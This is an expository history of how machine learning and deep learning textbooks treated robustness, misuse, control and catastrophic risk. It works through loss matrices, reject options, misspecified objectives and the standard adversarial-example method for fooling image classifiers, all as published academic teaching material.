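# Safety, control and risk in machine learning and deep learning textbooks

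## What a machine learning textbook could say about safety

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Deep learning, the part that uses neural networks with many layers, produced the AI systems of the 2020s. Students usually learn about both through a university course and its textbook, so the textbooks are a fair record of what people in the field thought newcomers needed to know. For decades, they mostly covered statistics, optimisation and algorithms. Material on how these systems can do harm, and on whether people can stop them, came late. It appeared first in occasional sentences, then in single chapters, and eventually in whole textbooks on AI safety.

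"Safety" can refer to robustness, misuse, control or catastrophic risk. It helps to separate these because a book can discuss one at length while leaving out the rest. Each relates to a different part of the mathematics that every introductory course teaches, so this section starts with the mathematics.

### The papaya problem

In their theory textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) ask the reader to imagine arriving on a Pacific island where people eat a lot of papayas. The newcomer has never eaten one and wants to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya in the market will taste good. So the newcomer buys some, notes the colour and softness of each, eats them and records whether each one tasted good.

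Each papaya supplies an input x (here two numbers) and a label y (1 for tasty, 0 for not). A model h is a rule that turns any x into a predicted label. A loss function ℓ is a number that says how bad the model's output is on one example. Training makes the average of that number small over the m training examples:

L_S(h) = (1/m) · [ ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₘ), yₘ) ]

With the simplest loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this average is the fraction of training examples the model gets wrong.

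A low average on the training examples proves little. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that memorises every papaya in the sample and calls all others "not tasty". Its training error is zero, yet if half the island's papayas are tasty it is wrong half the time in the market. (Textbooks call this overfitting.) What the newcomer cares about is the expected loss over the whole distribution D of papayas on the island:

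L_D(h) = the expected value of ℓ(h(x), y) when (x, y) comes from D

Textbooks call a model's expected loss over the data distribution its risk. "Statistical risk" is a clearer name, because the term does not refer to danger to people. Nobody has the whole distribution to compute this risk exactly, so students learn to estimate it on a test set of examples kept out of training.

The i.i.d. assumption, that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution, links the two formulas. A short argument from the same book shows why this assumption matters. Suppose the newcomer chooses among N candidate rules, one of which is perfect, and picks one that made no mistakes on the sample. A rule is bad if its statistical risk is above ε. A bad rule gets one random papaya right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets m independent papayas right with probability below (1 − ε)^m,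 which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad rule makes no mistakes on the sample is then at most N·e^(−εm). With a thousand rules, ε at 10% and a hundred papayas, the bound is about 4.5%.

This is an impressive guarantee from a hundred pieces of fruit. It holds only for papayas from the same island.

### Where the four concerns enter

Robustness means continuing to perform well under distribution shift, noise or deliberate attack. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose strategies, learned in an office, might be dangerous on a factory floor. The robot was trained on D but now works on a different distribution, so the bound above does not apply.

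An attacker is a harder case than a new building, because the attacker chooses inputs to fool the model. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on learning systems, describe spammers who misspell words typical of spam and add words typical of legitimate messages. They also warn that, of two classifiers, the one that is more accurate on ordinary data may be less robust under attack. If so, a test on i.i.d. data gives the wrong ranking for a system that will be attacked.

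Control is people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. One threat to it is a misspecified objective, a loss or reward that a system can optimise without achieving what its designers wanted. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). A factory runs on a program for maximum productivity of bottles, and its owner may go bankrupt on a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. More data would not have saved the owner, because a wrong objective can do harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", as Amodei and colleagues write. The owner's delay in finding out matters as much as the objective. Wiener expected machines to work through their data faster than people could follow, so operators would be able to turn a machine off but would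 not know until too late that they should.

Misuse is different again, since nothing in the textbook picture is broken. Take a model that writes e-mail. Its average loss is low, the test data match the training data, and the objective is the one its designers intended. A fraudster then uses it to write phishing messages. No term in either formula depends on who is using the model or why, so a student could master every chapter on training and testing without meeting the problem. (The spammer who tries to get past a filter belongs under robustness. That person is attacking the system, whereas the fraudster is its user.)

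Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm to a whole society or to humanity. In the extreme case, called existential, the harm is extinction or permanent loss of control. Catastrophic risk is defined by the size of the harm, and any of the other three problems could lead to it in a system with enough power. Wiener's example was a learning machine that decides when to press the nuclear button. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because getting enough experience from real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differ from what people want for their country, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. This is the same problem as in the bottle factory, but at a larger scale. Catastrophes also add a statistical difficulty, because an average over past examples gives no weight to a disaster that has never been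 among them.

### Levels of coverage and the choice of books

This scale measures how much space a book gives a concern, so a poor chapter ranks above an excellent paragraph. A book is silent on a concern if a search of its text finds nothing about it. The next level is a passing mention, which is a sentence or a paragraph inside a discussion of something else. The higher levels are a section with its own heading, a full chapter, and a whole book. The same book often has different levels for different concerns.

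A textbook matters to this history if many courses assign it or many researchers cite it, and if its text can be searched. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009) easily meets these conditions. As a small piece of evidence, the University of Central Florida's library lists it for courses in machine learning and data mining across two colleges. The text has been easy to get since at least October 2009, when a Harvard blog post, *Elements of Statistical Learning (Online)* (2009), pointed readers to a free, searchable PDF of the second edition on the authors' website. Requiring searchable text biases the choice towards recent books and authors who post their work. For an older book, the contents pages and index may be all that anyone can check online.

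### Why an index misleads

Looking up safety-related words in a textbook's index turns up passages that aren't about safety and misses passages that are. The word "risk" is the best example.

The printed index of the 2014 Cambridge edition of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* has four entries containing the word "risk". "Risk" leads to pages 14, 24 and 26, where it is the expected loss L_D. "Empirical risk" is the training average L_S. "Empirical Risk Minimization" is the practice of choosing the rule with the smallest training average, and "Structural Risk Minimization" is a variant that also takes account of how complex the rule is. None of the four refers to harm. The book's papaya example shows the difference between statistical risk and harm. If 70% of the island's papayas are tasty but none in the sample happen to be, training may return the rule "no papaya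 is tasty". That rule has a statistical risk of 0.7, but the worst consequence is that someone misses out on tasty papayas.

A count of "risk" would therefore make this book look preoccupied with danger. A reader could just as easily make the opposite error and conclude that the book does not address any of the four concerns, because the same index has no entry for "robust", "control", "safety", "adversarial", "misuse" or "alignment". Yet section 1.3 contains a paragraph on learning from an adversarial "teacher", with the example of a spammer who tries to mislead the designer of a spam filter. That is at least a passing mention of robustness on the scale above. A full-text search finds this paragraph, but it also finds "safety" in a chapter 1 passage about rats testing whether their food is poisonous.

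The other words are also ambiguous. "Alignment" can mean making a system pursue the aims its designers or users intend, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use "axis aligned rectangles", whose sides run parallel to the axes of a graph, as a simple class of rules. In textbooks on language models, "alignment" often refers to certain training methods. "Control" commonly refers to control theory, the engineering mathematics of steering physical systems. Even *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a document about safety, lists control theory in its opening paragraph among the fields with which AI research has merged.

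Within a page, "robust" can describe both a property that protects a model's user and one that helps an attacker. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) says that one would expect a good image classifier to be robust to small changes in its input. It then reports that adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong, are themselves "relatively robust", meaning that the same altered image fools other networks too.

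For these reasons, a claim that a book doesn't mention a topic is worth little unless it comes with the edition, the text searched and the search terms. Page numbers also depend on the edition. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, the definition of risk is on page 14 of the printed book and page 35 of the free copy.

### When each concern could have been taught

A textbook author can hardly be blamed for leaving out research that did not yet exist, so the dates below show when there was research to cite.

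| Year | Work | Concern | What it offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | Wiener | Control, catastrophic risk | An essay in *Science* |
| 1965 | I. J. Good on "ultraintelligent" machines | Catastrophic risk | An essay in a computing annual |
| 2004 | Attacks on spam filters | Robustness | Results on simple classifiers |
| 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues | Robustness | Experiments on deep networks |
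| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | Control, robustness | A list of research problems |

The early entries are warnings and hardly amount to a literature. Wiener was writing about the machine learning of his time. After 10 to 20 hours of play, IBM's checkers programs could beat the person who had programmed them, and Wiener took this as proof that such machines were already not fully under their makers' control. He advised making certain, before running any machine too fast to interrupt, that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire" and not just an imitation of it. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, was more hopeful, and held that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also guessed that it would probably use vast artificial neural circuitry, a guess that has held up well. But his best-known passage, on machines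 that design better machines, ends with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of research on existential risk from AI, describes most thinking before 2000 as extremely speculative. That seems right, and it limits what we can expect of older textbooks. A pattern recognition textbook of the 1970s could have included a paragraph on Wiener, but not a whole chapter on safety, because there were no methods to put in it. More formal work began in the 2000s, much of it in the language of decision theory and at new institutes outside the machine learning mainstream. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide public, so textbook authors who left out catastrophic risk after that had probably heard of it.

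Robustness has the strongest claim to earlier treatment. Biggio and Roli date the first seminal work on attacks against learning systems to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to a spam e-mail could get it past a linear classifier while leaving it readable. A classification of attacks followed in 2006 and a workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2007. Many papers instead date these attacks from the work on deep networks in 2013 and 2014, which Biggio and Roli call the field's primary misconception. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) supports the substance of their point by noting that linear classifiers have the same weakness as deep ones. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits the 2013 paper with the first observation, which is fair for neural networks but overlooks the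 earlier work on spam filters. A general textbook from 2010 or later that uses spam filtering as an example without discussing attacks on the filters had at least six years of published work to draw on.

The key date for control is 2016, when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, restated Wiener's worry in terms any machine learning student would recognise and proposed experiments. The paper found a sizable body of earlier research on distribution shift but much less on misspecified objectives, so a textbook from before 2016 has less excuse for omitting distribution shift. It also gave textbook authors a respectable reason to stop short of catastrophe, because it argued that accidents could be discussed productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, which tended to make the discussion speculative and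 imprecise.

Of the four, misuse is the hardest to date using this literature. The 2016 paper lists the military implications of autonomous systems among related concerns, cites work on them, and then turns to accidents, which it defines as unintended. Intentional harm falls outside that definition, so an author who used the paper as a guide to AI safety would have had little prompting to write about misuse.

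## Statistical learning textbooks from 1973 to 2014

Richard Duda and Peter Hart published *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis* in 1973, and some of the books that followed it stayed on reading lists for decades. Gales recommends four of them in *Statistical Pattern Processing*, the notes for a Cambridge engineering course: Christopher Bishop's first textbook, on neural networks (1995); the 2001 revision of Duda and Hart with David Stork; David MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003); and Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006). Czech Technical University (2017) still recommended the Duda, Hart and Stork revision as a classical text but warned that some sections were obsolete. Other students of the period learned from Tom Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997), *The Elements of Statistical Learning* by Hastie and colleagues (2001 and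 2009), Kevin Murphy's *Machine Learning: A Probabilistic Perspective* (2012), or *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014).

These textbooks teach some good mathematics for dealing with harmful mistakes, though none of them is about safety. Much of this mathematics would fit into the ten or so pages on decision theory in Bishop's 2006 book.

### Uses and futures in the introductions

Bishop opens with a machine that reads handwritten digits from US zip codes. He goes on to the yield of a chemical plant, a network that learned backgammon by playing itself perhaps a million times, and real-time face detection in video. He uses face detection to explain why programs simplify their inputs, since the computer has to process a huge number of pixels every second. He does not discuss who put up the camera, which would matter to a reader thinking about misuse.

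The other introductions are similar. Hastie and colleagues name medicine, biology, finance and marketing as fields with vast amounts of new data. *Understanding Machine Learning* lists search engines, fraud detection and cars with accident prevention systems, among other applications. When these authors discuss the future, they describe more data and more uses for it. Mitchell imagines computers that learn from medical records which treatments work best for new diseases, and houses that learn to save energy. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write that there is valuable information in archives too large for people to make sense of.

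A search for "misuse", "attack", "safety", "ethics" and "catastrophe" found no matches in the first nine pages of Bishop's 2006 edition or in its pages on decision theory (39 to 47). There were also none in the two prefaces and eighteen chapter titles of Hastie and colleagues' second edition, or in the preface, contents and index of the free 2014 copy of *Understanding Machine Learning*. So these parts of the three books do not discuss misuse or catastrophic risk.

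Robustness gets better coverage. In his 1997 textbook, Mitchell introduces a program that learns checkers by playing against itself, and warns that it may never encounter positions that a human champion would be likely to play. He adds that most theory assumes the training and test distributions are identical, and that this assumption often fails in practice. He mentions the problem only in passing, but he describes distribution shift clearly.

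*Understanding Machine Learning* goes further in its chapter on online learning, where the learner predicts one example at a time and then finds out the right answer. Suppose again that there are a thousand candidate rules, one of them perfect. The learner predicts whatever most of the remaining rules predict, then discards every rule that was wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, because the majority was wrong. After nine mistakes fewer than two rules can remain, so only the perfect one is left and the learner makes no more mistakes.

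The argument holds even if the examples are not independent or don't come from a fixed distribution. An opponent could choose every example and still cause at most nine mistakes. But one of the rules has to be perfect, and the learner has to see the right answer after every prediction. A spam filter gets this feedback only if its users keep reporting its mistakes.

### When one mistake is worse than another

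The simplest loss function weights every error equally, which textbook authors knew was often unrealistic. Duda, Hart and Stork use the example of a fish-packing plant that sorts salmon from sea bass. Customers don't mind some salmon in cans of sea bass, but they object strongly to sea bass in cans of salmon, so the plant should tolerate more errors of the first kind to avoid the second. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, mistaking a tiger for a cat is less severe than mistaking it for a whale.

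Bishop's example has higher stakes. A program examines an X-ray and has to say whether the patient has cancer. If it raises a false alarm, the patient suffers some distress and needs further tests. If it misses a cancer, the patient may die early for lack of treatment. Bishop writes the costs in a table, called a loss matrix:

| True state | Program says "cancer" | Program says "healthy" |
| --- | --- | --- |
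| Cancer | 0 | 1000 |
| Healthy | 1 | 0 |

Let p be the probability of cancer given the X-ray. Saying "cancer" costs 1 if the patient is healthy, so its expected loss is 1 − p. Saying "healthy" costs 1000 if the patient has cancer, so its expected loss is 1000p. The program should say "cancer" whenever that has the lower expected loss:

1 − p < 1000p, which means p > 1/1001

The program diagnoses cancer when the probability of cancer is above a threshold of just under 0.1%. The threshold would be 50% if the program only had to make as few mistakes as possible. A patient with a 1% chance of cancer is still diagnosed with it, because the expected loss is 0.99 with that diagnosis and 10 without it.

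A few pages later, Bishop supposes that 1 in 1,000 people in the general population has cancer, and points out that a program that labels everyone healthy would then be 99.9% accurate. With the losses from his earlier example, that program has an expected loss of 1 per person (a 0.001 chance of losing 1000). A program that labels everyone as having cancer does slightly better, with an expected loss of 0.999 (a 0.999 chance of losing 1). With these numbers, the rule flags the average person before anyone has taken an X-ray, so the X-ray is useful mainly for clearing people.

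Murphy used very different costs when he taught decision theory at the University of British Columbia in 2007. In his slides, UBC's *CS340 Machine learning Decision theory*, the choice is between surgery and no surgery. Operating on someone without cancer costs 100. For a patient with breast cancer, surgery costs 10 and no surgery costs 50. If the only possibilities are breast cancer and no cancer, surgery is the better choice when

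10p + 100(1 − p) < 50p, which means p > 100/140, or about 71%

For the same kind of disease, the threshold for action is 0.1% under one textbook author's table and 71% under another's. The two thresholds are consistent, because an unnecessary operation is much worse than an unnecessary follow-up test, but the difference shows how much the decision depends on the table.

### Declining to decide

A program can decline to decide when it is unsure, which textbooks call the reject option. Bishop suggests that an automatic system could classify the X-rays that leave little doubt, "leaving a human expert to classify the more ambiguous cases". Of the tools in these books, this is the closest to human control, since it gives some decisions to a person by design. Murphy also teaches the reject option in his 2012 book and recommends it for fields such as medicine and finance.

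In the basic form, the designer picks a threshold θ, and the program refers a case to the expert if its most probable answer has a probability of θ or less. If θ is 1, every case is referred. If there are K possible answers and θ is below 1/K, no case is referred, because the most probable answer always has a probability of at least 1/K.

The basic form doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. Suppose θ is 90% and a patient has a 5% chance of cancer. The program calculates a 95% probability that the patient is healthy, which is above θ, so it doesn't refer the case to anyone. But with Bishop's loss values, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 50.

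Bishop notes that the reject option extends easily to unequal losses, and leaves the details as an exercise. Suppose that asking the expert carries a fixed loss of 0.1. Referral then has the lowest expected loss when both 1000p and 1 − p are above 0.1, which means for any p between 0.01% and 90%. The patient with a 5% chance of cancer now sees the expert. Almost everyone else does too, because an average member of the population starts at 0.1%, and the X-ray has to cut that tenfold before the program can clear them by itself. The program might therefore save radiologists little time.

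### Strange inputs and bad data

The reject option works only if the program's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, but a model can be extremely confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. For example, suppose healthy patients score around 0 on a blood test and patients with some disease score around 4. The two groups are equally common, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For a score of x, Bayes' rule gives odds of e^(4x − 8) to 1 that the patient has the disease. A score of 2 gives even odds. A score of 20 gives odds of more than 10^31 to 1, so no practical reject threshold would send this patient to an expert. But 20 is sixteen standard deviations above the mean for patients with the disease, and a broken machine is a much more likely explanation than the disease.

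The standard remedy is novelty detection, in which the program also estimates how probable the input itself is and raises a warning if that probability is very low. The odds above compare the two groups with each other, so they can be huge even when the score is very improbable for both. Bishop, who had published research on the subject in 1994, gives it a sentence or two, saying that an estimate of the probability of inputs can help detect new data for which "the predictions may be of low accuracy".

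Bishop also explains why many systems lack such an estimate. To get one, the designer has to model the inputs as well as the answers, which can waste computation and takes far more data than classification alone requires. Learning the probabilities of the answers directly takes less data and computation, and learning a function that turns inputs straight into decisions takes even less. These simpler methods may be just as accurate on familiar data, but a program that uses them cannot detect unusual inputs. Designers who choose them give up some safety to save data and computation, though Bishop treats the loss as one of convenience.

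Robust statistics deals with bad values in the training data. Bishop proves that the best prediction is the mean if the loss is the squared error, and the median if it is the absolute error. The median is less sensitive to bad values. If someone records the readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 but types 140 instead of 14, the mean rises from 12 to 37.2 while the median stays at 12. Murphy's 2012 book has a section on robust linear regression, which applies the same idea to fitting a line by using loss functions or probability distributions that give less weight to large errors.

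"Robust" here means only that these methods protect a model from occasional bad values in its training data. They give no assurance about inputs that an attacker alters after training. They can also make a system less safe, because they reduce the influence of extreme observations. The median is the better summary if the 140 was a typing error, but if it was a real pressure reading from a boiler about to explode, the median discounts the most important observation.

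### Where the costs and probabilities come from

Decision theory takes the loss matrix as given. MacKay's short chapter on the subject begins by calling it trivial, apart from computational details, and Bishop writes that the decision stage is "generally very simple, even trivial" once the program has the probabilities. Both are right about the arithmetic, but choosing the losses is difficult, and neither the data nor the theory helps with that.

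If the loss for a missed cancer is set at 100 instead of 1000, the threshold rises from about 0.1% to about 1%, and a patient with a 0.5% chance of cancer goes home instead of having more tests. Choosing between 100 and 1000 means judging how much distress and expense for healthy people is worth accepting to save one ill person. Patients, hospitals and insurers could reasonably disagree. If a hospital enters its own losses and leaves out the patient's, the method will minimise the hospital's losses. This is a misspecified objective, as described in the previous section, and Wiener's bottle factory had the same problem.

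Bishop recommends estimating probabilities first and applying the loss matrix afterwards, so that users can revise the matrix without retraining the model. His reason is practical, and he mentions financial applications, where the losses change from time to time. The separation also keeps the value judgement in a small table that a doctor or regulator can read and dispute. In a system that goes directly from X-ray to decision, that judgement is built in during training and is hard to inspect.

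The method also assumes that the probabilities are right for the patients it is used on. With a threshold as low as 0.1%, small errors matter. If the program reports a probability of 0.05% when the true figure is 0.5%, it sends the patient home at an expected loss of 5, about five times the loss from ordering more tests.

Bishop shows how to correct one such error. Because cancer is rare, a designer might train a model on X-rays from equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, which makes it overestimate the probability of cancer in the general population. Bishop corrects this by dividing each class's predicted probability by that class's share of the training data, multiplying by its share of the population, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a reported 90% chance of cancer becomes about 0.9%.

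The correction requires the true rate, and it assumes that the images from ill and healthy patients look the same as they did in training. That assumption may fail if the hospital buys a new scanner, and the formula does not detect this. Later textbooks covered more general methods for distribution shift.

In principle a loss matrix can include a catastrophe. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed disaster has a loss of one billion. Minimizing expected loss then means acting whenever the probability of disaster is above about one in a billion. No ordinary data set could show whether the probability is above that threshold, so the decision would rest almost entirely on the model's assumptions, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust it.

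### Scope or judgement

These authors may have left out misuse and catastrophic risk because they thought the risks were small, or because they thought the subject belonged in another book. The prefaces better support the second explanation. None of the authors argues there that the risks are small, and the omissions they do explain are technical. Hastie and colleagues say they left out directed graphical models for lack of space. The closest their prefaces come to discussing harm is acknowledging that the first edition's colours were unfriendly to colour-blind readers. Bishop writes in his preface that his book "focuses on concepts and principles" and leaves practical aspects to a companion volume.

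The textbooks left out or only touched on some technical topics where control would naturally come up. A misspecified objective does the most obvious damage in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that maximise a reward. Bishop describes reinforcement learning in one paragraph and says that a detailed treatment is beyond the book's scope. *Understanding Machine Learning* concentrates on a passive learner, which is given labelled records and has no influence over which ones.

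In the same book, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write that machine learning, unlike traditional AI, aims to use the special abilities of computers to complement human intelligence, not to imitate intelligent behaviour. Anyone who saw the field that way would naturally leave worries about machines escaping human control to the AI textbooks. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, the leading textbook of that wider field, did discuss the ethics and risks of AI, including existential risk, in its 2009 edition.

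Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* that engineering students often learn professional ethics in separate units or whole courses. A textbook author could therefore also assume that someone else was teaching it. Burton and colleagues think AI students should learn ethical theories alongside search, planning and learning.

Prefaces are imperfect evidence, because authors rarely explain omitting something that never occurred to them or that they thought too silly to mention. Scope still seems the better explanation for the absence of catastrophic risk, but it is a weaker explanation for the absence of attacks. Spam filtering is the first machine learning task in *Understanding Machine Learning*, and its chapter on linear predictors could easily have included the 2004 results on evading spam filters.

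## The 2016 textbook Deep Learning and adversarial examples

*Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, has about two pages on attacks on learning systems, a subject the statistical textbooks barely touched. Goodfellow was well placed to write them because he had co-authored both of the papers, from 2013 and 2014, that drew deep learning researchers' attention to adversarial examples. Bengio had led one of the three research groups that kept working on neural networks when most of the field had lost interest.

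The book has three parts. Part I teaches the mathematics and the basics of machine learning. Part II covers the established methods, which the authors call "essentially solved technologies", and Part III covers research that might matter later. The authors wrote the book for university students and for software engineers who have no background in machine learning but want to start using deep learning in a product quickly. They tell engineers who only want a working system that they can stop at the end of Part II. Engineers who do so will miss any discussion of danger from page 475 onward.

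### Coverage, chapter by chapter

The text runs to 710 pages in twenty chapters, and no chapter title refers to any of the four concerns. Most of the chapters have only mathematical or technical section headings, from linear algebra at the start to Boltzmann machines at the end. The relevant material is in a few places:

| Concern | Level of coverage | Where in the 2016 printed edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
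| Robustness | Section | 7.5 on noise, 7.13 on adversarial training, 15.2 on moving a model to a new distribution |
| Misuse | Passing mention | Card fraud, page 99 |
| Control | Passing mention | Performance measures, page 101; human operators, page 412 |
| Catastrophic risk | Silent | – |

The index has no entry for "safety", "security", "privacy", "ethics", "fairness", "misuse", "control" or "robustness". A search of pages 1–35, 99–108, 255–275 and 411–421 for "safety", "ethics", "attack" and "catastrophe" also found nothing. The entry "silent" in the last row is based on the headings, the index and those pages, which include the whole introduction and its remarks about the future.

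The word "misuse" appears in an example where a credit card company models its customers' buying habits to "detect misuse of your cards". This refers to a thief using someone else's card, rather than a fraudster using a machine learning model. On the same page, Goodfellow and colleagues present programs that generate images and speech as a way to avoid expensive or boring work, such as labelling every pixel of a video game landscape by hand. They don't discuss forged pictures or voices there.

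On control, *Deep Learning* warns that it is often hard to choose a performance measure that matches what the designer wants the system to do. Chapter 8 adds that training cannot directly minimise the number of wrong answers, because that number doesn't change smoothly with the weights. The program minimises a substitute instead, so what it optimises is "even more different from the quantity that we truly want to optimize". Wiener's bottle factory example involved a similar gap, and Amodei and colleagues made such a gap a central problem of AI safety in the same year as the textbook. But the textbook's examples are technical, such as whether a transcription system should get partial credit for a partly correct answer. Like Bishop's book, it leaves reinforcement learning out of scope, although its introduction calls the extension of deep learning to reinforcement learning a "crowning achievement".

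Chapter 11 returns to the reject option with a real example, Google's Street View software, which reads house numbers from photographs so that the numbers can go on a map. If the program is less likely than a person to read a number correctly, it should pass the photograph to a person. The project's goal was to match human accuracy, about 98%, while the program handled 95% of the photographs. *Deep Learning* recommends this arrangement when a human operator can occasionally take over and a wrong decision can be harmful, which in this example means making the map worse.

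### How to turn a panda into a gibbon

Section 7.13, "Adversarial Training", opens with the question of whether neural networks that had begun to match people on i.i.d. test sets for some tasks also had a human-level understanding of those tasks. One way to find out is to search for inputs that a network gets wrong. Szegedy and colleagues did this and found that networks with human-level accuracy were wrong nearly 100% of the time on inputs built to fool them. Many of these inputs looked the same to a person as the originals they were made from.

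The method in the book's figure needs only one step, and it uses the same tool as training. A gradient is a list of slopes. During training, the program calculates how the loss J would change if each weight in the network rose slightly, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and calculates how the loss would change if each *input* rose slightly, then adjusts the inputs to raise the loss:

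x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. ∇ₓJ is the set of slopes with respect to the inputs, "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, and ε is the size of the step. Suppose an image has three inputs, with slopes of 2, −0.5 and 0.1, and ε is 0.007. The attacker adds 0.007 to the first and third inputs and subtracts 0.007 from the second. If the slopes stay about the same over that small step, the loss rises by 0.007 × (2 + 0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.018.

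If the attacker's only limit is that no input may change by more than ε, the best attack moves every input by the full ε in whichever direction increases the model's error. The attack therefore needs only the sign, even though the first input matters twenty times as much as the third.

The figure shows this step applied to a photograph of a panda, with GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google:

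| Image | Network's answer | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photograph | Panda | 57.7% |
| Pattern of signs alone | Nematode | 8.2% |
| Photograph plus 0.007 × pattern | Gibbon | 99.3% |

A person sees the same panda in the first and third images. The pattern alone looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet classifies it as a nematode (a kind of worm) with low confidence, so the pattern is not a faint picture of a gibbon.

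The confidence figures are a problem for the reject option. If a designer sends every image with a confidence of 90% or less to a human expert, the expert reviews the genuine panda, which the network had classified correctly, while the system accepts without review the altered image that the network misclassified as a gibbon.

### Many small changes

The authors' explanation is that networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear function multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the output, input i contributes ε times the size of its weight, and the total change is

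ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

This sum grows with the number of inputs, and images have a lot of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, which makes 150,528. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01. A change of 0.007 in one typical input moves the output by 0.00007, which is nothing. The same change in all of them moves it by

0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5

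If the model converts its output score to a probability with the logistic function, a change in the score from −5 to 5.5 raises the probability from about 0.7% to 99.6%. With only 100 inputs, the score would have changed by 0.007.

Random noise of the same size changes the output very little. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, most of the contributions cancel, and the output typically changes by about 0.03 (assuming that all the weights are the same size), nearly 400 times less than the attacker's change. A designer could therefore find that a model is very stable under random noise and still not know how it would do against an attacker.

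GoogLeNet is not a linear function, so this calculation is only an illustration. Goodfellow and colleagues call excessive linearity one of the primary causes of adversarial examples, and say that in some experiments the function a network computes is highly linear. On their account, networks are vulnerable because designers build them mainly from linear parts, which make training easier and made deep networks practical.

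### Adversarial training as regularisation

The remedy in section 7.13 is to train the network on adversarial versions of its training images as well as the originals, keeping the correct label for each. This pushes the network towards giving the same output everywhere in a small region around each training example.

A purely linear model cannot learn to do this. The same change to its input changes its output by the same amount everywhere, so the only way to make the model less sensitive is to shrink its weights, which also weakens its response to the features that matter. A neural network's output can stay nearly constant around each panda image and still change quickly between pandas and gibbons. *Deep Learning* uses this to argue for starting with a very flexible kind of model and then applying aggressive regularisation, which means using techniques that reduce a model's error on new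 data.

*Deep Learning* covers adversarial examples in Chapter 7, on regularisation, because adversarial training can lower the error rate on the ordinary test set, with no attacker involved. The book mentions computer security as one area where adversarial examples matter, but describes it as "beyond the scope of this chapter".

*Deep Learning* also describes how adversarial examples can help a network learn from unlabeled images. An unlabeled image can be useful if the model's guess about it is probably right. The program finds a small change to the image that would alter the guess, then trains the network to give the same answer before and after the change. The book calls the altered images virtual adversarial examples. The method assumes that a small change does not turn one kind of object into another, which is reasonable for images of animals such as pandas.

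In slides for a talk at Berkeley in October 2016, Goodfellow (2016) reported that with both kinds of training, the error rate of a program that sorts news stories by topic fell from 7.40% to 6.97%. The improvement is real but gives little reason to change how people think about the technology. The conclusions on the last slide begin with "Attacking is easy" and "Defending is difficult".

That warning about defence would have been useful in the textbook. Leaving computer security out of a chapter on regularisation was sensible, but after page 261 the index has no entries for adversarial examples and only three for adversarial training, on pages 262, 265 and 521. The section is also in Part II, among the "essentially solved technologies". An engineer who followed the book's advice on what to read would learn that a model can be made to classify a panda as a gibbon, and that training on such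 images improves test scores. The engineer could easily conclude that the problem was under control, although one of the authors told an audience that same year that it was not.

### The missing part

Goodfellow later supplied much of what the chapter left out. A talk by Goodfellow (2018) describes two ways in which an attacker breaks the i.i.d. assumption. The first is to shift the distribution towards unusual inputs, such as a doctored stop sign. The second, which is easier to overlook, is to make the test examples dependent by repeatedly sending one input that fools the program. If a program reads 99.9% of road signs correctly in tests, an attacker who keeps sending one of the signs it misreads can still reduce its accuracy to zero. Adversarial training that lowers the average error does not help much if the program still misreads one such sign.

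The fullest statement for a general reader is *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (2018), a magazine article for computer scientists. In it, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot write that machine learning has traditionally assumed a benign environment, with no adversary. Their main example is a picture of a stop sign, altered so that a network classifies it as a yield sign. A car that relied on the network might drive through the junction if it had no fail-safe, such as a map of known stop signs.

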